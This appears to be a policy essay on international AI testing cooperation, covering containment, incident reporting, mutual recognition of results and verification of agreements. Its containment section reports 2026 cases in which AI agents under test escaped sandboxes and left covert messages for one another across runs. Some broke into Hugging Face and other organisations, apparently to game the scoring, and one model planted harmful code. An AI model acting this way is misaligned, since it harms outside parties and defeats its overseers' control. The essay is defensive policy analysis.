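Someone who helps write a shared tool can plant a flaw in it. A flaw in test software might let a partner read another state's results. Bucknall and colleagues also describe a backdoor in a verification tool that would let a state appear to comply with an agreement it was breaking. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. Open code lets every state look for flaws, but reviewers may miss a deliberate one that a skilled programmer has made to look like an ordinary mistake.

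Independent builds protect against a different trick, in which a partner publishes clean source code but distributes an altered program. If the same code always produces an identical program, any state can build its own copy and compare it with the one distributed. Trask, Messing and colleagues note that one honest builder can expose the substitution by publishing a mismatch. But this check can't reveal a flaw in the source code itself. For the most important tests, two states could write separate programs to the same specification, as Singapore and South Korea did, and investigate any difference in the results.

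States can also run separate copies of the testing software on their own machines, with no connection to the partner. A planted flaw then can't easily send information back to whoever planted it, though it could still falsify a result. But each state has to inspect and install every update, and if one falls behind, their scores may no longer be comparable. To prevent this, they can agree on a fixed version for each joint test and update between tests.

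None of these measures deals with honest safety work that also makes a rival's models more capable. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, made them safer and improved their performance. General test software probably gives rivals little extra help, because many similar tools are already available. Shared computing power is more dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues argue that on a joint system each side could at least notice what the other was doing, but that benefit disappears if the states keep separate copies. A sensible compromise would be to share code with rivals, but to share computing clusters, realistic cyber ranges and the best techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities only with allies.

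## Containing models under test and warning other countries of incidents

A site that tests models' hacking ability can itself cause harm. Testers give a model attack tools and a goal, and switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. They rely on containment, the technical barriers that keep the model from affecting outside systems. In 2026, models acted on outside systems without permission during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, a contractor and Britain's AISI.

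### How the models got out

In the best-documented case, a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. The models ran as agents in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) but needed to install software, which an internal OpenAI service supplied. Many runs shared that service and a single login. Agents in supposedly isolated runs could therefore leave one another messages on the service, and they also used it to escape their sandboxes.

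| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training runs that lacked files they needed began leaving notes on the service, and some reached the internet through a flaw in it | An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking evaluation took administrator control of the service | After an alarm on 27 June, staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that they need not stop it |
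| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity made the service unavailable | Staff took it offline, closed the flaws they had found and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw and, from 11 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking in its datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. METR, a research group, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. On either account, a test that rewards success can lead a capable model to try to get past its barriers.

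The earliest escape attempts occurred during tasks the agents could not complete. One task involved a spreadsheet with links to blocked files, and another required a database the agents could not access. Test designers should therefore check that every task has a solution inside the sandbox. The July agents that devised a new way to exchange messages had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. This suggests, though it does not prove, that a leak during training can teach a model to look for others.

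Outside scrutiny of the case was limited. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes most of the missed alarms described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* explains that a coalition of AI policy and research leaders wanted the US government to investigate with help from independent auditors.

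On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, one of the models made an unauthorised attempt to get at money and also placed harmful code in a repository from which programmers download software. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the code ran on 15 systems. The Center for AI Safety judged the damage limited.

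Government testers at AISI also had incidents. In 10 of their 122 runs with cyber safeguards off, a model took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Meta and Google had incidents too, both at the same contractor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a common pattern in the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British researchers: models tried to cheat on hacking tests by leaving the test area instead of solving the problem.

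### One shared environment or many separate ones

If several governments test in one common environment, a single mistake can affect all of them. A shared service had this effect within OpenAI, because agents in one run could use it to pass what they found to agents in others. The contractor case shows that two rival developers can already depend on the same supplier's precautions, even if no government planned it.

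Separate environments avoid this problem but vary in quality. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance per year of a flaw that lets a model out. Ten institutes with separate environments then have a 40% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.95¹⁰), usually at only one institute. If all ten share one environment, the chance falls to 5%, but a flaw would expose all ten. Either way, an average of half an institute is exposed per year. Sharing lowers this average only if the pooled money and expertise make the common environment safer than the separate ones. That is probably the case for a small institute with no security team.

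A reasonable compromise is for institutes to share the design, inspection results and repairs, while each runs its own copy with its own logins. A flaw in the design would still exist in every copy, but a model that escaped at one site would not gain a route into the others. Each institute should also add at least one barrier from a different supplier. After its own failure, OpenAI similarly concluded that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another.

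Repairs need to reach every copy quickly, and one repair may not be enough. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, but by 8 July agents had escaped again through another one.

### What containment costs in realism

Test sites often have weaker protection than ordinary business systems because their owners assume that nothing inside can do damage. The law firm Allens (2026) warns that such sites tend to have less monitoring and broader access, and advises organisations to design every control as though someone will get round it. The main ways to contain a model differ in how much they distort the test.

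| Measure | What it does | Cost in realism | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated (air-gapped) network | Removes every connection to outside systems | High: real attackers can look things up and download tools | Testers must load everything in advance |
| Simulated internet | Gives the model copies of websites and services | Moderate: the model may notice gaps or recognise a test | Expensive to build and keep current |
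| Filtered internet access | Lets the model reach approved sites only | Low | The filter itself can become the way out |
| Independent inspection before a run | Has outsiders try to break the barriers | None | Days of delay, and outsiders learn how the site works |
| Authority to stop a run | Lets a named person halt the test at once | Some: stopped runs are incomplete | False alarms and lost computing time |

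An air gap is especially difficult for governments because most institutes reach a frontier model through its developer's servers. A fully isolated site needs its own copy of the weights, which few developers will hand over. The alternative is to test on the developer's premises. A less strict arrangement keeps the model on the developer's servers and puts the simulated targets in a sealed network. One narrow link carries the model's commands in and the results back. Testers then have only that link to guard, although a model might still find a flaw in it.

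A simulated internet lets the model behave more naturally, but a model that assumes everything is simulated may be less careful if it reaches a real computer by mistake. Testers should therefore make sure that no real address works from inside the simulation, rather than rely on the model to tell the difference.

Inspection should be the easiest measure to accept because it leaves the test unchanged, but it covers only the set-up on the day. OpenAI's network rules varied from one kind of run to another, and its staff rebuilt part of the environment in two days before they resumed testing. A useful rule would require a new inspection after any such change.

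The authority to stop a run matters most when staff think they understand an alarm. Hacking tests constantly produce suspicious activity. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly traced an alarm to a test but let the test continue, and the break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. It would be safer to stop a run whenever activity appears outside the approved targets, and restart it only after someone has shown that the barriers still hold. Institutes should report stopped runs separately, because the most capable attempts may be the ones that set off the alarm, and leaving them out would make the model look weaker than it is.

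Testers can also switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse while keeping those that monitor its actions. OpenAI found that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Such monitoring barely reduces a test's realism if it alerts staff without blocking the model.

These measures let the institute test in stages. It can start on an isolated network and move to a simulated internet if the first results leave an important question open. It would allow filtered access to real sites only when the answer could change a decision.

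### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They want an international body to set industry-wide containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They would have frontier models start on air-gapped networks under independent oversight. The signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient and want organisations that develop or test such models to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on formal rules.

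The proposal builds on an earlier letter, reported by Fortune (2024), in which scientists called for national authorities that would respond to AI incidents and cooperate across borders, with an international body to follow. The new letter proposes specific tasks for that body.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. Some security specialists agree with him about the cause. Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). The letter itself makes much of the same point, describing some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists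 Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*).

OpenAI's timeline partly supports LeCun. The shared login and the alarm that nobody acted on were ordinary failures that a competent security team could have prevented. But the agents also found flaws in the software service that were unknown to its maker, and they kept looking for ways out after OpenAI had blocked them. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developer intends) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The Center for AI Safety expects models' abilities to improve faster than computer security, which would make good security practice increasingly inadequate.

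Officials can set containment standards without settling this argument. If LeCun is right, standards are the normal remedy, since governments already use them to prevent engineering failures in buildings and aircraft. The disagreement matters more for how strict the rules should be in a few years, and for whether some models will be too dangerous to test outside an air gap.

The EU's AI Act may not be enough on its own, although the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that it can deal with the risk from rogue AI systems. The Act's duties on security and incident reporting may not apply to the research prototype that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The Act also places no duty on a foreign government's testing institute.

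### What should count as an incident

A registry or warning system needs a definition of an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, in which AI has contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Neither category suits warnings between governments. The incident category would leave out a model that broke through a barrier but did no damage. The hazard category is too broad because it includes entries such as *Scientists and Nobel Laureates Warn of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urge Global Regulation* (2025), which records only a public warning about future AI.

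How test sites report an incident should depend on how far the model got. If it tried to leave and failed, the institute could log the attempt and share the totals periodically. If it got past a barrier but stayed inside the test environment, everyone using the same environment should be told promptly, because their copies may have the same flaw. If it reached any system outside the approved targets, the institute or developer should warn the authorities, even if it did no harm. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to warn the authorities by 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the shared service, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

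Victims, as well as developers, need to report incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July and had already told law enforcement, but it did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI knew by then that its agents had taken over an internal service, but did not connect this with Hugging Face until 20 July. A registry that received both reports would have had a good chance of matching them sooner.

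### Twelve weeks to warn Australia

An OpenAI model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Most of that time passed before OpenAI became aware of the access, which took 44 to 74 days, depending on which day in August it found out. The government heard 10 to 40 days later. If a rule had required a warning within three days of discovery, Australia would still have waited at least 47 days. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company little reason to look hard for incidents, so it works best alongside a duty to search the logs of every high-risk run within a few days of the run ending.

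In this case the developer was American and the affected system Australian, so a report to US or EU authorities would have helped Australia only if they had passed it on. Those who defend the affected system, usually the country's cybersecurity agency, most need the first warning. They can act on a short message that gives the time of the access, the systems involved, how to recognise the activity and whether it is still going on. The explanation of what went wrong can follow weeks later, because a warning that has to wait for the developer to finish its investigation will arrive too late to be of much use.

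### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an "incident line" before the leaders' summit that month, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The White House announced the line after the summit as part of a wider dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the line or what notice each side would give.

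Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had broken into its systems. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and investigators had traced the activity to American computers, officials in Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the US government. A prompt message from Washington would have offered them another explanation, though they might not have believed it.

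There is no public evidence that the channel works yet. In a November speech, Bessent still spoke of creating it, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's Russian-language article *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). On 16 November, VOA (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the channel was not operational and that the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Public statements had not explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

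Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. Neither article mentions the incident channel starting work.

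Contact between senior officials may be enough for one grave crisis, but it is poorly suited to frequent technical warnings, which need staff on duty at all hours, an agreed form and regular test messages. The channel also depends on developers reporting incidents to their own governments. In July, the US government could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents before OpenAI had noticed them.

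### Reporting to a regulator and warning other states

Mandatory reporting to a regulator does not depend on a company's goodwill. The regulator can punish companies that fail to report, compare reports from different firms and notice when several have the same flaw. But a company that fears a fine will probably consult its lawyers first, describe the event as narrowly as it can and wait until it is sure. Laws protecting company secrets may also prevent the regulator from warning another country.

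Confidential reporting between states can be faster and franker than public reporting. A government can pass on a suspicion it cannot prove, along with technical details that would help attackers if they became public. But countries outside the arrangement receive no reports, and nobody can enforce it among those inside. A government may keep quiet to protect a national company, or because its own intelligence service wants to use the flaw.

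Industry proposals leave more to the companies. A letter on OpenAI's website calls on frontier developers to share "credible threat assessments" with governments. These assessments can help defenders prepare, but each company decides which threats are credible, and it may be slowest to recognize those from its own models.

Governments can get most of the benefits by connecting the two systems. A developer would have to send its regulator a short first notice within a day of learning that a model had reached an outside system. The regulator would pass the technical facts, but not the company's secrets, to the affected country within another day. To encourage early reports, the law could bar the regulator from using the notice as evidence for a fine but still let it investigate the incident. The developer should also warn the affected country's cybersecurity agency directly, because a regulator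 under political pressure might withhold the notice.

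## Making one country's test result count in another

A government can act on a warning that later proves slightly wrong, but before it restricts a model because of a test run abroad, it needs to know who ran the test, how, and on which version of the model. It can investigate this every time or agree in advance to rely on certain foreign testers. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one authority accepts test results or certificates produced under another.

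### Four degrees of reliance

Suppose AISI sends the EU's AI Office the hypothetical hacking report from earlier, in which a model completed 28 of 40 tasks with its safeguards off. The AI Office could rely on the report to four different degrees.

| Degree of reliance | What the AI Office would do | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Treat it as a tip and perhaps investigate | Nothing |
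| Using the data | Check the logs and weigh them with its own evidence | Nothing |
| Accepting the result | Treat 28 out of 40 as established | The right to demand that someone repeat the test |
| Accepting the decision | Restrict the model because British authorities judged it too dangerous | Its own judgement of the risk |

A regulator that only reads another country's report or uses its data keeps its full discretion. A regulator that accepts the result can no longer reopen the measurement, but it still decides how to act on the result. Negotiators should write down which degree of recognition they mean, because a minister who hears "mutual recognition" may assume that a foreign authority will make the decisions.

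### How chemical regulators share data

The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system requires member countries to accept each other's test results, but not each other's regulatory decisions. The *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) legally binds members to accept, for use in their own assessments, chemical-safety data that a laboratory in another member country has produced by agreed methods.

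The OECD tells countries thinking of joining that the duty applies only if a study meets three conditions. The laboratory must have followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a national programme must have inspected the laboratory, and that programme must have passed an OECD evaluation.

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for running a laboratory, covering who is responsible for a study, written procedures, raw records and archives. Governments developed it after some of them discovered in the 1970s that laboratories had submitted fraudulent studies, according to the OECD (2015). Inspectors can use the records to check a study long after it ended. National inspectors visit laboratories periodically and audit some of their studies. About every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries visit each national programme and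 watch a full inspection. A country that receives a study can therefore rely on these checks without sending its own inspectors abroad.

All 38 OECD members take part, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand, but they do not all have the same rights. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists Chile, Iceland and Luxembourg as members without a successful evaluation, so they must accept other countries' data without the others having to accept theirs. Argentina's participation covers only industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides, so other countries need not accept its studies of medicines. A country outside the OECD also starts by accepting others' data, and the others must accept its data only after its inspection programme has passed evaluation.

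A state that receives a valid study cannot ask for a repeat, but it interprets the results itself. It may require further tests if it needs more information, and it may use studies that did not follow the OECD's rules. It can also keep a product off its market even if another member allows it.

An OECD case study estimates the savings at about €318 million a year, against costs of €8 million to €9 million. The estimate depends on surveys that asked companies what would happen without common rules. From their answers, the OECD assumed that a second country would refuse 30% of the data on industrial chemicals and 35% of the data on new pesticides. Testing a new pesticide ingredient costs about €21.5 million, so repeating 35% of that work would cost roughly €7.5 million in each additional country. The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* gives a newer estimate of the savings, around €410 million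 a year.

One weakness of the system that would matter for AI is that every country depends on the inspectors in the laboratory's home country. In early 2020, German authorities were investigating LPT, a laboratory that had carried out some of the studies used to assess the weedkiller glyphosate. LPT had lost its operating licence at one site over suspected breaches of animal welfare rules, and media reports alleged that it had manipulated results, according to BfR's *Animal welfare provisions and Good Laboratory Practice* (2020). The European regulators reassessing glyphosate announced that they would reject LPT's studies if the fraud was proven or there were serious doubts about its procedures. But in March they had "only a suspicion", they wrote in *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020), published by the Dutch pesticide authority, Ctgb. Regulators in several countries therefore had to wait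 for the inspectors of one German state.

Good records also do not guarantee that a study looked for the right harm, and an AI laboratory could likewise keep perfect logs of a test that measures the wrong thing. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) raised this problem in the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, they objected to regulators using GLP as a criterion for choosing which studies to rely on. In *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009), the same critics accepted the rules' original purpose of setting record-keeping standards and making fraud less likely. Tyl (2009), who had directed some of the criticized studies, defended studies that follow official guidelines in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*.

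Regulators can also reach different answers from the same data. Since 2006, they have proposed five safe levels of exposure to bisphenol A that differ by a factor of 250,000, according to *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, an analysis by the German Research Foundation's food safety commission. The commission criticises the European food safety authority for basing its 2023 value on a mouse study that failed several of the commission's criteria. The freedom to disagree may reassure governments worried about their independence, but it won't reassure companies that want the same answer in every country.

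### How security certificates cross borders

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers the security of information technology products. A developer hires a licensed laboratory, which examines the product against a Security Target, a document listing the security properties that the laboratory will check. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The participating states also periodically assess one another's certification bodies.

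Some participants in the Common Criteria arrangement, such as Australia, issue certificates, while others only recognise them, according to Common Criteria India's *International Partners*. The arrangement had 33 participants in December 2024, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Cyprus joined in July 2025 to recognise certificates but not issue them, according to its Digital Security Authority. A recognition-only role would suit a country that uses AI models but has no testing institute.

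Common Criteria evaluations have seven levels of thoroughness. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, CCRA participants recognise certificates only up to level 2, plus checks on how the developer repairs flaws, unless the certificate is based strictly on a collaborative protection profile, which is a shared set of requirements for one type of product. The present arrangement dates from 2014 and replaced a version that covered certificates up to level 4. States probably trust foreign laboratories less with deeper evaluations because these depend more on the evaluator's skill and are harder to check from a report.

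For national security reasons, the arrangement also lets a state refuse to recognise a certificate for an application that involves protecting classified information, but only for that application. The wording published by Common Criteria is also softer than the OECD's, since participants "should" recognise one another's certificates, whereas OECD members "shall" accept data.

A state that recognises a certificate comes close to accepting a foreign decision, because it accepts another authority's verdict that the product passed. But the verdict is narrow, and a buyer still has to check whether the evaluated properties are the ones it needs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* states that a certificate is not an endorsement or warranty by Canada's certification body or by anyone who recognises it.

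Another weakness is that certificates can become outdated before they expire. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* lists NetIQ Access Manager 4.5, an access management program, with a certificate that ran from November 2019 to November 2024. The certificate covers only the version the laboratory examined, and most software changes many times in five years.

For AI, the OECD's system is the better starting point because its inspectors approve laboratories instead of products. When a developer releases a new model, the laboratory's approval remains valid and only the test must be repeated. An AI agreement could also borrow the Common Criteria arrangement's ceiling on which tests members recognise. Governments could at first recognise one another's simple automated tests, and leave out tests of whether AI agents can hack or models can help build biological weapons until they trust the laboratories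 more.

### What recognition would need for AI

Laboratories would first need accreditation, in which an independent body checks their staff, procedures, security and records. Each accreditation should cover only one kind of danger. A laboratory that tests chatbots well in ten languages may have no expertise in hacking, just as Argentina's approval for pesticides does not extend to medicines. The OECD's ten-year interval between visits would be far too long for AI, because a laboratory's methods can become outdated within months.

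An accredited laboratory can still miss things, so it should also take proficiency tests, in which it analyses a case whose correct answer the organiser knows. An organiser could take an open model, train some copies to have a dangerous ability that appears only under skilled prompting, and mix them with unaltered copies. Each laboratory would have to identify the copies with the ability. The Network's joint exercises could not provide this check, because they compared testers' scores with one another, not with a known correct answer.

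A proficiency test needs many cases to be useful. If a laboratory finds the hidden ability in all 10 altered models, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10), at 95% confidence). To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 10%, it would have to find the ability in all of 29 models. The organiser should also include some cases unannounced in the laboratory's ordinary work, since staff may take more care when they know they are being tested. Even then, a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that a model learned in ordinary training.

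The agreement must also specify which version of the model the test result covers. The receiving regulator can compare a hash of the tested weights and safeguards with a hash of those in the product on sale. If the laboratory never has the weights, the developer has to supply the hash, and the regulator needs some way to check it.

A shared report format would save each regulator from working out how a foreign laboratory did its test. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* explains that every Common Criteria certificate comes with a certification report and the Security Target. An AI report could follow the same pattern, with one document listing the dangers the laboratory looked for and another describing its access, methods, results and their uncertainty. NAAIMES's guide treats preregistration (agreeing on the experiments before the model arrives) as best practice.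 Regulators could then see whether a laboratory had changed its plan after a bad result. The guide also recommends numbering each version of a test, so that nobody mistakes a change in the test for a change in the model.

A clean result also needs an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test, even if the developer changes nothing. A finding that a model can do something dangerous needs no expiry date, because it remains true of that version for as long as anyone can use it.

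Finally, the receiving state should keep a right to retest. The OECD's system does not allow this, partly because repeating a study is expensive and kills more laboratory animals. An AI test harms no animals, and a second laboratory can often repeat it in days. Developers could still suffer if 20 governments each demanded their own retest. The agreement might therefore let a state retest at its own expense within a fixed period, and delay the release longer only if it can identify a specific fault in the first test.

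### What EU law allows

Article 39 of the AI Act is the EU's closest equivalent to these systems. It allows a testing body from outside the EU to do the work of a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products. The EU must have an agreement with the testing body's home country, and the testing body must meet the requirements for EU notified bodies or an equivalent standard.

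Article 39 of the EU AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems, such as some used for biometric identification. Developers may assess many of these systems themselves, without an outside check. The Act does not use notified bodies for general-purpose models, so an agreement under Article 39 would not allow AISI or CAISSI to certify a frontier model for the European market.

A foreign result on a frontier model can still reach the AI Office either through the developer's own safety file or as the independent evaluation under the Code of Practice. In both cases, the office uses the data but keeps full discretion, so the developer cannot insist that it accept the result.

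The Commission may appoint outside experts under Article 92. They must be expert, diligent and independent of developers, but the Act does not require them to be EU citizens. A British scientist could therefore take part, though the evaluation would still be the Commission's own. This is a sensible way to use foreign expertise, although experts who work for another government may face conflicting duties of secrecy.

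The EU would probably have to amend the Act or conclude a new kind of agreement before European officials could order a developer to reduce a risk based on a foreign test alone. In the meantime, the AI Office and a foreign institute could plan a test together, with experts appointed by the Commission taking part from the start, so that both authorities could use the same set of runs.

### When a developer can choose its laboratory

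Mutual recognition can weaken regulation even if every laboratory is fairly reliable. Suppose five laboratories each wrongly pass a dangerous model 10% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that all five catch the model is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A developer that can try all five and show regulators a single pass will therefore succeed about 41% of the time, compared with 10% if there were only one laboratory.

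Regulators can reverse this effect by assigning two laboratories in advance and requiring the model to pass at both. The chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Assigning the laboratories matters as much as requiring two passes, because a developer that could try all five and present any two passes would still succeed about 8% of the time.

Requiring a model to pass at two laboratories increases the chance that a safe model will be rejected. If each laboratory wrongly fails a safe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 19%. The regulators could send disputed cases to a third laboratory, which would examine the logs of both tests before running its own.

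Even where developers choose their own testers, regulators can make it harder to hide failures. Laboratories that follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) keep a master schedule of their studies. AI testing laboratories could similarly register each test in a common list before it starts, so that a regulator who received one passing result would also see any other tests the developer had not mentioned. The list would not include tests run privately, which may be the developer's best way to find out which laboratory is likely to pass its model.

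These figures all assume independent errors, which is less realistic when laboratories share methods. If two laboratories use the same tasks and the same grader, a dangerous model that one wrongly passes will often pass at the other for the same reason. Suppose 5% of dangerous models exploit a flaw common to every laboratory, and separate mistakes bring each laboratory's total error rate to 10%. Two assigned laboratories would then both pass a dangerous model about 5.3% of the time, more than five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. If all their errors came from the shared flaw, the second laboratory would catch no dangerous models that the first had missed.

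Shared flaws also reduce what a developer gains from trying several laboratories. In the same example, the developer's chance of getting at least one pass from the five falls from 41% to about 28%. This should give regulators little reassurance, because models that exploit the shared flaw pass at every laboratory. This is another reason for the two assigned laboratories to design their tests separately, even if they write their reports in the same format.

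### The objections

One objection to mutual recognition is that if every pass counts equally, developers will prefer the fastest and most lenient laboratory, and governments that want to attract AI companies may tolerate one. Assigning laboratories to developers removes most of this incentive, and proficiency tests can expose laboratories that miss too much. But someone then has to suspend a laboratory that fails, and may hesitate if it belongs to a close ally. Inspectors may also be lenient if they expect the colleagues they are judging to inspect them later. The agreement should therefore set the pass mark for proficiency tests in advance and make suspension automatic for laboratories that fall below it.

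Others worry about sovereignty. A state that accepts another country's test results but makes its own regulatory decisions keeps the most important power. It can also cap the level of assurance it accepts and add a national security exception, as the Common Criteria participants did. These terms address the legal worry better than the practical one, because a small country without its own testers is free to disagree with a foreign result but has little basis for doing so. It would be in a stronger position if the agreement gave it access to the test logs and let it ask a second laboratory for a retest.

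The hardest objection is that models change faster than certificates can be renewed. A developer may alter its safeguards every week and give an agent new tools overnight. A short expiry period for certificates helps. Nobody can repeat a full evaluation every week, but a laboratory could run a small set of checks after each change. Those checks can miss an ability that appears only when the model is combined with a new tool.

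This problem affects passes far more than findings of danger. If a laboratory shows that a model can break into a hospital's network, a later update does not make that finding wrong, and governments can leave the developer to prove that it has removed the danger. Governments could therefore start by accepting one another's findings of danger, as long as the logs come with them, since a careless or hostile tester could report a danger that does not exist. They could wait to recognize passes until proficiency tests have shown which laboratories rarely miss dangers.

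## Verifying an agreement between rival states

Governments that recognise each other's test results assume that the other side is mostly honest, but rivals cannot assume this. A state that has promised to limit its AI development could gain a great deal by cheating, and it can order its companies to help. Model tests alone would not detect the cheating, because testers examine only the model they are shown, and the state may be running a prohibited one elsewhere.

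Testing every model on public sale would not be enough either. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American think tank RAND, that such tests would miss models used in secret, for instance for cyberattacks or research. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers' requests and fake the results. And the model's answers may not reveal how the developer trained it, which could be what the agreement restricts.

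### The four steps of verification

In a declaration, a state reports what it has and does, such as where its data centres are, how many AI chips they hold and which models it has trained. Monitoring means collecting information about those sites over time, with instruments or cameras. In an inspection, people from the other side or an international body visit a site to check the declaration. Detection occurs when the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the state has broken a rule.

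Evidence will often be ambiguous, so an agreement should set out in advance how to respond when it is. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and then a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers. Punishing a proven breach is a separate matter, usually called enforcement.

To verify a rule on large-scale AI, inspectors have to answer four questions:

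1. Did the state use its declared computers in the way it claims?
2. Do those declared uses obey the rule?
3. Did the same computers also do work that the state left out?
4. Does the state have other large groups of AI chips that it has not declared?

A cheating state will exploit whichever check is weakest, so even a perfect answer to the second question, which model tests address, helps inspectors little if they have no good answer to the fourth.

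### What three rules would require

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for extra duties. If one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 290 days. Inspectors need to know how many chips each data centre has, how long they ran and what they were doing. They can then use a method called compute accounting, in which they add up the declared work and check whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

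If inspectors can explain 95% of the activity in a cluster of 100,000 chips, the unexplained 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips working full time, which would take about 19 months to reach the limit. A state with ten such clusters would have the equivalent of 50,000 unexplained chips, and if it could combine them in one training run, it would reach the limit in 58 days. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better methods of distributed training, which spreads one run across several sites, may force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres.

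A rule against releasing untested models needs different evidence. Inspectors would want a valid test result and proof that the tested model is the one in use. They could get that proof by comparing hashes or attestations from secure enclaves. Outsiders will usually notice if a company sells an untested model but may not notice if a ministry uses one internally, so inspectors would also have to show that no large group of chips was running an undeclared model.

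Verifying the third rule, that developers must keep certain safeguards switched on, requires evidence for as long as the model is in use, because an operator could remove a filter the day after an inspection. Equipment outside the operator's control would have to record a random sample of real requests and answers. Inspectors could then rerun the requests on the declared model with its safeguards on and check that the answers match. This method would probably still miss a stolen or secret copy running on a few chips, since most verification methods are designed to detect thousands of chips working for months. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing the model's weights from leaving a data centre and monitoring that site closely.

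The compute limit is probably the easiest of these rules to verify because breaking it takes so much equipment. It is also the crudest, since the number of operations is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous.

### How far random inspections help

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so they choose some at random and hope that the risk of discovery deters cheating. Suppose a state declares 100 data centres and breaks the rule at three of them. Inspectors visit 20, and a visit always reveals a breach. The chance that they miss all three is

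(80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.508,

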